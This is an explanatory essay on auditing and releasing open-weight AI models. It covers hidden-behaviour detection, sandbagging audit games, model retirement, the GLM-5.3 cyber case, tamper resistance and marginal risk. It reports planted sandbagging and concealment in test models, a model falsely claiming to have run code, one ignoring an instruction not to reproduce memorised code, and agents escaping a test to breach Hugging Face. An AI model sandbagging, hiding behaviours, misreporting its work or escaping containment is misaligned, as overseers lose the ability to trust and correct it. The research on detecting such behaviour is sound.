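Fine-tuning can reveal things a model has learned but does not normally show. A few examples will not teach a model much chemistry, but they may restore its access to chemistry knowledge that its developer trained it to withhold. Fine-tuning is also a realistic test of how an open-weight model could be misused, since anyone can fine-tune it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore says that a worst-case assessment of such a model has to include malicious fine-tuning.

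Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned the idea into a measurement. They train a model on blatant examples of a behaviour they suspect, but allow only a random fraction p of the trainable weights to change. Then they calculate

R = (score after training fraction p) / (score after training all of them)

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. If all the weights can change, almost any model picks up the behaviour, and if too few can change, none does. In between, a model that already has the behaviour picks it up faster than one that does not.

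Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt suggested that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers also trained five matching models without the fault. Ten kinds of prompting attack drew the misbehaviour from both groups at about the same rate, so the attacks did not show which models had the fault. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished the faulty model from its match in all five pairs.

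The method also detected a fault in a released model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Other researchers had discovered this through a large automated search for prompts. With 5% of the trainable weights free to change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found. A reviewer using this method needs to suspect a particular behaviour but does not need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. They also note that a closed developer could let reviewers use the method by modifying its fine-tuning service.

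### Repeating a test on the same model

Downloaded weights do not change, whereas developers of closed models update them and eventually switch them off. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from major providers. By June 2026, 71.6% relied on at least one model that its provider had retired or scheduled for retirement. For 1,348 papers, none of the closed models they used was still available, so nobody could rerun those experiments through an official interface.

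In safety work, access to old versions of a model matters most when people disagree. If a developer disputes a finding or announces that it has fixed a fault, an outsider needs both the old version and the new one to check. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues more broadly that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or interprets models. That seems too strong for evaluation, because many people use closed models, and a warning about one can be useful this year even if nobody can repeat the test next year.

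### Auditing games

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The objective they planted was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers, and they trained the model further to conceal it. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

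The better-equipped teams in the game had the training data as well as the weights, and people who download an open-weight model usually lack that data. The game is therefore better evidence for full openness than for publishing weights alone.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run largely by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. A team of three or four reviewers received five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbagging, meaning they did worse on tests than they could, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest. Some of the five models also had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to confuse the reviewers.

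In the first phase, the reviewers had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and use probes, but could not train the models. They judged only one of the five correctly, which is worse than random guessing would do on average. They missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three honest models. They had relied too much on transcripts, in which the planted habits looked suspicious. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model, but the double negatives also triggered them.

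In the second phase, the reviewers had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models, but they still got only two of the five right. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from a test did always restore its full performance on that test. However, the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is much less of a problem for a reviewer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be than for one who wants to know whether it is deceptive, because measuring the danger only requires bringing out the model's full ability. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

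Games with human reviewers are slow, and a reviewer who has learned the answer can't replay one. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the reviewers with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran it more than 11,000 times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with sample chats that showed it or with documents that described it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had another tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

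| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus continuing raw text without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, another AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the three techniques did no better than conversation.

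White-box tools did not reliably beat plain conversation. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more effectively not to confess, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. They made a large difference in some cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the auditing agent succeeded once in 16 runs with conversation alone and eight times with a sparse autoencoder. But it succeeded 15 times when it could choose the first words of the model's answers and had help writing prompts.

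Part of the trouble was that the agent sometimes ignored a tool, followed false leads or failed to see what the evidence meant. With a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a better agent might find more with the same tools.

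These results count more against interpretability tools than against publishing weights. Sheshadri and colleagues classify the three most successful techniques as black-box because they don't look inside the model. But all three require control over the exact text the model receives, including the markers for each turn. Anyone running downloaded weights has that control, while chat services usually don't allow it.

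*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that an auditing agent with black-box tools did best on models that spelled out their planted bias in their written reasoning. The correlation between the agent's success and this disclosure was 0.79. This suggests that questioning a model may be enough when its reasoning reveals the bias. Someone who runs the weights can read all of that reasoning, while a closed service may hide it or show only a summary.

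*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, which lets reviewers query a system and see its outputs, is the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Steering and fine-tuning alter the model, so a reviewer who uses them still has to check whether the original ever behaves the same way.

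### Whether findings carry over to closed models

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* found that 53.6% of the studies it counted from the era of large language models used at least one open-weight model. Meta's models appeared in 15,126 papers, Alibaba's Qwen in 8,788 and DeepSeek's in 3,815. The count covers all kinds of language-model research, so the share in safety research could be higher or lower. But the sandbagging game, AuditBench and the studies of censorship and limited fine-tuning all depended on Llama, Qwen or Gemma.

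Some of this work clearly helps people test closed models. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing prompts with an open model's weights and then trying them on the closed models. Open weights are therefore useful to attackers as well as reviewers.

Findings about particular behaviours generalise less well, even between open models of similar size. Google's Gemma 3 27B produces what looks like emotional distress after several rounds of conversation, but Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B do not. Kane and colleagues used this difference to test their method. A reviewer who studied only Gemma and assumed the other two behaved the same way would have been wrong about both, and would have no better grounds for assuming it of Claude or GPT.

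Size is another obstacle, because many outsiders cannot afford to examine the internals of the largest models even when the weights are free. The open-weight models in the count above average 24.9 billion parameters per paper, and Kimi K3 is more than 100 times as large. Casademunt and colleagues limited their white-box experiments to models that fit on a single graphics processor, but they tried their best black-box methods on larger open models. The strongest of those methods also worked on DeepSeek-R1 and on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters.

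Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted faults may also be easier to find than faults that arise during ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal workings. Reviewers' failures on open models are therefore probably more informative than their successes. If a team with the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model cannot tell which copies are sandbagging, there is little reason to trust a similar team with only an interface to a more capable model. The exception would be a model that reasons openly about sandbagging, which Taylor and colleagues say might be easier to catch.

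### Who does the reviewing

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists as a benefit of release that regulators, civil society groups and independent researchers can all evaluate a model. But releasing weights does not oblige anyone to evaluate them or fund the work. AISI's reviewers spent 240 person-hours on five models while colleagues played the developer. Those colleagues had supplied test results and promised that any sandbagging would be measurable, which is not promised in real releases.

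Some of the people doing this work are employed by governments or AI companies, and are not the independent reviewers that supporters of open weights have in mind. A government institute led the sandbagging game. All four of the recent auditing papers discussed here, on sandbagging, censorship, limited fine-tuning and AuditBench, have at least one author from Anthropic, which keeps its own weights private. These researchers were mainly developing methods, and they chose models that suited their experiments. None set out to decide whether a particular release was safe to use, and a less popular model may get no serious review.

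Reviewers also work faster if the developer tells them how it built and tested the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information, including training data, computing, risk tests and use after release. The average was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier, although the criteria had become stricter. The five companies with open-weight flagship models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, which averaged about 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs, with an average of 81, account for that lead. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, and their open models are far more influential.

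The gap between 30 and 35 may not mean much, because DeepSeek and Alibaba did not submit reports. The index's staff had to search for the information themselves, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher. Meta did submit a report and still finished in the bottom half. Publishing weights does reveal a model's size and architecture, which several closed companies keep secret. According to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others scored nothing for basic information about their models. None of the 13 companies, open or closed, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

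Safety tests are another gap in what developers publish. Özcan and colleagues point out that when Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, it published no assessment of them against its own safety framework, which did not commit it to publishing one. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper reports that the developers of popular recent releases had given little consistent or detailed information about which safety measures they had taken. An outsider can still test the finished model, but may waste weeks on questions that the developer has already answered.

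### Deep access by invitation

Casper and colleagues describe several ways a closed developer can let chosen reviewers do most of what weights allow without publishing the weights. The developer could build a research interface that runs gradient calculations, probes and fine-tuning on its own servers and returns only the results. It could give reviewers a mock model and mock data to develop their tests on, then run the finished tests on the real model and data. Or it could bring reviewers into a secure room on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules could deter leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

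A research interface has to be flexible enough for tests its designers did not foresee, but some of the results it returns could help an outsider reconstruct the weights. Secure rooms are more flexible, but reviewers have to travel to them, and only a few can work there at once.

Reviewers invited by a developer could learn more than the public learns from an open-weight release. The developer can show them training data, code and internal test results, and give them access to its most capable models. They would then not have to draw conclusions about a closed frontier model from a smaller open one.

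The developer decides which reviewers get access, what they can examine and often what they may publish. Casper and colleagues argue that without legal requirements, companies have strong reasons to keep access shallow, because a thorough review might expose weaknesses and lead to bad publicity or lawsuits. As of early 2024, all publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had been black-box. Companies have also lobbied on access. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better checks than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. At the end of 2025, Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let third parties assess their models before deployment.

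Other researchers can't easily check an invited reviewer's conclusions, since they would need the same invitation. With public weights, anyone who doubts a result can repeat the test, including people the developer would not have invited. But invited reviewers can start before release, when the developer can still retrain the model or hold it back, while most outsiders get the weights only after release.

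## What a safety finding can change once weights are public

A reviewer who finds a serious fault in a closed model can report it to the one organisation that controls every copy. Once the developer has reproduced the fault, it can block the requests that trigger it while it looks for the cause. Anthropic, for example, uses automated systems to screen queries to its closed models for hacking and biological weapons risks, and it can shut down accounts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The developer can also search its records for people who have exploited the fault. Later it can retrain the model and move every user to the new version, or return them to an old one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after release because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It returned ChatGPT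 users to the earlier version without their having to do anything.

An open-weight developer can also reproduce a fault, publish a warning and train a better version. But it doesn't know who has the old version, so it can't contact them all. Users who hear the warning have to download the new weights, which can be hundreds of gigabytes or more for the largest models, and repeat any fine-tuning. Deleting the original from Hugging Face stops downloads from that page, but copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere still work.

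| What the developer wants to do | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Block harmful requests | Adds a filter on its own servers | Can filter only its own service; everyone else decides for themselves |
| Stop a known abuser | Bans the account | Has no account to ban if the abuser runs a copy |
| Find out who exploited the fault | Searches its logs | Has no logs from other people's machines |
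| Correct the model | Replaces it for all users | Publishes a new version and hopes people switch |
| Withdraw the model | Switches it off | Removes its own download page |

Old copies of ordinary software also stay in use, and some servers ran the vulnerable version of OpenSSL long after the fix for Heartbleed came out. But the owners of unpatched servers were likely victims, so they had a good reason to install the new version. Many faults in open-weight models also give users a reason to switch. A hospital that learns that its model invents drug interactions will want a better one. If the fault is that a model helps criminals, though, the criminals have no reason to replace it.

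Developers and hosting companies keep some control over the largest models, because few people can run them at home. GLM-5.3's weights, for example, come in 141 files and need data-centre hardware (Vonk, *Open weights, no brakes*, 2026). Many people therefore use such models through a hosted service, where the operator can filter requests and ban accounts. But an attacker with some money can rent the same hardware and run a private copy. That copy includes any safeguards trained into the weights, but anyone running it can circumvent or remove them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, also acknowledges this weakness in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

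### The GLM-5.3 case

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it held the weights back for two weeks for safety work. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in code and confirming that they are real. That was slightly above the 83.8% Z.ai gave for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 was much weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, completing 130 attack-development tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

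Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, training it further on longer and more varied tasks. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, explains in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* that Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws but did not intend its ability to exploit them to grow as much as it did. A developer may therefore not know what the model it plans to release can do until it has trained and tested it.

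During the delay, Z.ai gave selected partners early access and worked on its safeguards. It had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, so the other safeguards protect only Z.ai's own service. When it announced the model, Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the public weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

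Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights before. On August 17, less than a month after OpenAI signed the open letter in favour of open weights, its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with nearly the best hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

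Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28. In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American models. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Vonk summarizes the main results of both.

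| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |
| ExploitBench, complete attacks only | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Taking control of open-source programs | Anthropic | 4% | 6% (Claude Mythos Preview) |

GLM-5.3 looks nearly equal to the best American models in Anthropic's figures but well behind them in CAISI's. The difference comes partly from scoring, because CAISI took the best of three attempts and Anthropic counted every attempt. The rest comes from the choice of American model for comparison. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7, four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and had stronger models by September. A model that roughly matches Mythos Preview is therefore about four months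 behind, as CAISI estimated. Both organisations tested the American models with their safeguards off, so the results compare the models' capabilities, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

Fasano and colleagues then tested the safeguards in simulations. Simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In another trial, according to Vonk, a researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Copies altered to remove the model's refusals were online within days of its release.

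Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk notes that the company's report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, which could be both sincere and convenient. The report also says the model was released "without meaningful safeguards" and omits the two-week delay. But Anthropic is not the only source for the technical findings. The research group Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone visiting it in Firefox. On October 30, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that put the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

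The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. In a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory, which it had been explicitly told not to do. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the Irregular report, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

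All these reviews came after August 28, so they could not change the copies people already had. They gave security teams a measured estimate of what attackers could now do, and gave governments a reason to examine the next model sooner. Once a model is released, the practical response to a dangerous ability is often to fix whatever it can attack. The most direct repair here was to the browser, because Anthropic reported its bugs to the maintainer, who can correct the code and send every user an update.

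### Testing and training before release

A review that finishes before release can still lead the developer to retrain the model or withhold it. For an open-weight model, such a review has to test the effects of deliberate tampering. Casper says that few developers run these tests, and that researchers are not yet sure which ones are best.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Taking the role of an attacker with OpenAI's expertise, the researchers fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they used "capture the flag" contests, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.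 They then compared the altered models with other open models and with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models.

The altered models did worse than o3, which was below the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls "High" for either risk. They were slightly better than other open models in biology, but did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI counted these results in favour of release.

Testing an altered version of the model is more useful than asking the unaltered model harmful questions and counting refusals. It also gives the developer a clear reason to stop if the altered model is too dangerous. Outside experts reviewed the method, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision. The result can also become outdated. Two years later, someone could combine the same weights with better training data, search tools or agent programs, and the developer can't take the weights back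 if a repeat test then finds the model more dangerous.

A developer could also try to build a model that resists tampering. Most attempts add this resistance after the main training run, and they have worked poorly. Casper estimates that the best methods withstand at most a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred, which a determined person can easily exceed.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it works better to keep dangerous material out of a model's training text. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For some, they first used a list of terms to flag documents that might concern biological threats, then a classifier to decide which of those to remove. They then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats.

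The filtered models resisted training on that text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Casper, who worked on the study, calls it a proof of concept and warns that filtering at scale is difficult, because a filter has to catch nearly all the harmful text without removing much useful text. It is also unclear how the results carry over to a model such as Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters.

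Another limit of filtering is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. The method works best where the danger lies in specific facts that are hard to find, as it may in parts of biology. Hacking, by contrast, uses much the same skills as ordinary programming. GLM-5.3's gains came from practice on tasks, with the same base model as before, so removing hacking manuals from the original training text might not have prevented them.

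In the July statement in which Dario Amodei denied seeking a ban on open weights, Anthropic also pointed to its 2026 research with AE Studio, a technology company, on "modular training strategies". Modular training aims to keep a chosen kind of knowledge in a separate part of the network, so that a developer can include that part for trusted users and remove it before publishing the rest. Anthropic called such methods promising but did not claim that they were ready to protect a frontier release.

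In an earlier experiment with this kind of training, Shilov and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) set aside some of a small model's weights for biology and trained the model on English Wikipedia. Articles marked as biology could change only those weights, which the researchers deleted after training. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did for a model treated with a standard method of removing knowledge after training. The approach also handled labelling mistakes better than filtering did. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it as usual, but in this experiment much of what the model learned from unmarked biology articles still seemed to end up in the biology weights.

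Removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia is much easier than removing virology from a frontier model while leaving the rest of medicine intact. The developer would also have to keep the removed part secret, since a leak would let others restore the ability. Still, these two lines of work are more promising for open weights than refusal training, because they aim to remove the ability from the published model rather than just train the model not to use it.

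Another option is split deployment, which Casper mentions, in which the developer releases some of a model's layers and keeps the others on its own servers. Nobody can run the whole model without contacting those servers, so the developer can still monitor it or switch it off. But the user loses privacy and independence, which are much of the reason for wanting weights, and Casper says security and efficiency are still open problems.

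### Marginal risk

If a model can help with a cyberattack, it matters whether attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore argue that governments and developers should judge a release by its marginal risk, which is roughly

marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are public − expected harm if they are not

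Kapoor and colleagues say that an analyst estimating the marginal risk of an open model should first define the threat, then establish how much of it already exists and how well current defences cope. The analyst should then gather evidence of what the model would add and how easily people could defend against the addition, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, covering threats from phishing to biological weapons, they found the research too incomplete to estimate the marginal risk.

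The method prevents a common mistake. A chatbot that explains how a disease spreads adds nothing if the same explanation is in textbooks. The method can also reveal a real difference. Casper reports that people who make sexual images of children with AI prefer open models because these run offline, where nobody can moderate them. An image model behind an interface would not give them the same freedom, even if it could make equally realistic pictures.

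How much a release adds to hacking ability depends on which models the analyst compares it with. In July, the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, and it never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models, with safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. A month later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which could complete some of these attacks. It added a good deal of ability compared with other open models and less compared with closed ones, but people could use it without an account or a filter.

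Comparing each release with the open models that already exist can also make a large cumulative change look small. Suppose attackers with the best open model can carry out 10 of 100 kinds of attack, and each new model raises the number by two. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little. After ten releases the number is 30, but nobody has decided whether an increase of 20 is acceptable. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with earlier open models is open to this objection, though OpenAI also compared it with a closed model and with a fixed threshold, which does not change when competitors release models.

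The lag between open and closed models also matters, because while only closed models have an ability, their developers can offer it to defenders first. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the recent lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. They had less than five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, and the owners of the affected machines have to install it.

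A shorter gap therefore raises the marginal risk of a release, provided that the safeguards on closed models work. If attackers can easily get past them, they have had the closed model's capabilities since it came out, and the open release mostly makes those capabilities cheaper to use and their use harder to trace. Anthropic found that its test attacks failed against Claude, which suggests that closed safeguards offer some protection, but the finding covers only the attacks Anthropic tried. Once one capable open model is in circulation, another like it adds much less risk, so a developer that holds back a dangerous model may achieve little if a competitor releases a similar one the next month.

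### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The argument that open weights help defenders rests partly on the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from an ExploitGym test. After closed models refused to help, Hugging Face's staff used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2. Stronger hacking models existed at the time, and CAISI had judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. But GLM-5.2 was good enough, and Hugging Face could run it without needing anyone's permission.

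The attack came from a closed developer's own test, so keeping weights private had not contained it. The refusals also show how hard it is for a filter to separate attackers from defenders, who may send the same logs and questions. Closed developers can reduce the problem by registering trusted organisations, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their strongest security models. A large bank can probably register in advance, but a volunteer who maintains a small library may not think of it until the library is under attack.

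Z.ai made a similar argument when it announced GLM-5.3. It said developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and offered to scan public projects for bugs. By its own count, its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high-risk or critical, including some in the Linux kernel. These findings are useful if maintainers can keep up with them, but an attacker can run the same search and needs only one unrepaired flaw.

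The evidence from real attacks is so far hard to interpret. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits a prediction from a few weeks earlier that if Mythos had accidentally become an open-weight model in April, there would have been more security incidents, but the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had reached about the level of Mythos, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of a disaster. "Black October" followed, with a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures and more reports of hacks. Lambert mostly stands by the argument but is now nervous about it.

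Each disclosure means somebody found and reported a flaw, so a rise in disclosures does not settle the matter. Lambert also points out that an attacker needs more than a flaw. To use the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built, for example, a criminal would have to set up a malicious page and get people to visit it. Lambert builds open models and has a stake in the answer, but has made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

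Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model at the level of Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends working on tighter security for government and private systems instead. For software, this is sensible whatever one thinks of open weights, because fixing a flaw protects against every attacker who relied on it, including those using closed models. Delaying a release is still useful, because tightening security takes time and a few more months would leave fewer systems exposed.

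Amodei worries most about the balance between attack and defence in biology, where weapons might be quick to make and defences slow. His example of a fast defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. It is about the best case so far, yet most Americans were not fully vaccinated until well into 2021. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics. Giving every laboratory a copy of the model would speed up only some of that work.

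Amodei presents this as a question for tests to settle before release. Tests can show whether a model gives a novice much help, but they are less able to show how quickly a country could respond to a new disease. If the response would be slow, a model that helps attackers and defenders equally still favours the attacker.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, is less worried, though neutral on open weights overall. Alexander notes that most bioterrorists have been very incompetent, and that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. Alexander argues that AI should make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that the first small attack with AI's help would frighten governments into acting. On this view, campaigners who demand a ban now would lose the argument and use up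 their influence. Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress fast, so there might never be a small attack to serve as a warning.

Waiting is also a problem because a release is permanent. Governments that act after a first attack can stop later releases and order hosting companies to remove the model, but they can't collect the copies on private drives. This may be tolerable for hacking, because people can keep repairing software while the old models circulate. After a biological attack, anyone who wanted to copy it could still get the attacker's model, and the defences could take years to be ready.

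## How many different models are built from released weights

People alter released models for many reasons besides removing their safeguards. They may want a model that runs on a laptop, writes in a company's style or answers in Basque, and many of them publish the result. In its summer 2026 report on open models, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models built from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. This count doesn't show how much the models differ, because a derivative may be heavily retrained or may be the same weights in another file format. Most published models also have very few users.

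### How people make derivatives

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. It is the most flexible method and usually the most expensive, because the computer has to hold much more than the model itself in memory. A common setup stores each weight at two levels of precision, along with its gradient and two running averages of earlier gradients, taking about 16 bytes per weight. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 gigabytes, several times what a gaming graphics card has.

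Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. It keeps a matrix of weights W fixed and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, so it contains 67.1 million weights. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. A reduces the 8,192 numbers entering the layer to 16, and B turns those 16 into 8,192 corrections to the layer's output. A and B together contain 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. At two bytes per number, they take up half a megabyte, compared with 134 megabytes for W.

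The disadvantage is that the correction can depend on only 16 summaries of the input. These are often enough for a writing style or a narrow task, but may be too few for a language that was rare in the model's training data. A higher rank allows larger changes but takes more compute. After training, the maker can publish the small matrices as an adapter, which works only with the original model, or add BA to W and publish a complete set of weights.

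Merging combines models that already exist, without any training. If two people have fine-tuned the same base model W₀ into W₁ and W₂, a third can add some of each change to the original:

W = W₀ + a(W₁ − W₀) + b(W₂ − W₀)

Merging combines the weight changes from two fine-tuned models, and the numbers a and b set how much of each change to keep. An ordinary computer can do this, and the merged model sometimes has both models' skills. Merging works best on models fine-tuned from the same base model. Two networks trained separately may do the same job with their neurons in a different order, in which case averaging them would combine unrelated weights.

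The usual method of compression is quantization, which rounds the weights so each takes less space. The software picks a step size s, stores the whole number q = round(w/s) in place of the weight w, and uses s × q when the model runs. With a step of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 becomes 7 steps, or 0.14. Four bits can store 16 different values of q, and weights stored this way take about a quarter of the space they need at 16 bits. Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, has about 30 billion parameters and would take up 60 gigabytes at 16 bits. Quantized versions take up less than 20 gigabytes, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

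Conversion rearranges the file so that other software or hardware can use it. For example, llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on home computers, reads a format called GGUF, and Apple's MLX is designed for Apple chips. Many conversions also quantize the model. Without quantization, the new file contains the same model.

### Fine-tuning through a closed developer's service

Customers who buy fine-tuning from a closed developer need no hardware and little expertise, and they may be able to adapt a more capable model than any with public weights. Buying fine-tuning this way may be the better choice for teaching a model to fill in a firm's forms or imitate the firm's tone.

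But the finished model stays on the developer's servers, under the developer's rules. Customers never have a copy, even if the contract grants them exclusive use, so they cannot merge the model with another, compress it, run it on their own machines or give it to someone else. If the developer retires the underlying model or closes the account, customers are left with their training examples and have to start again elsewhere.

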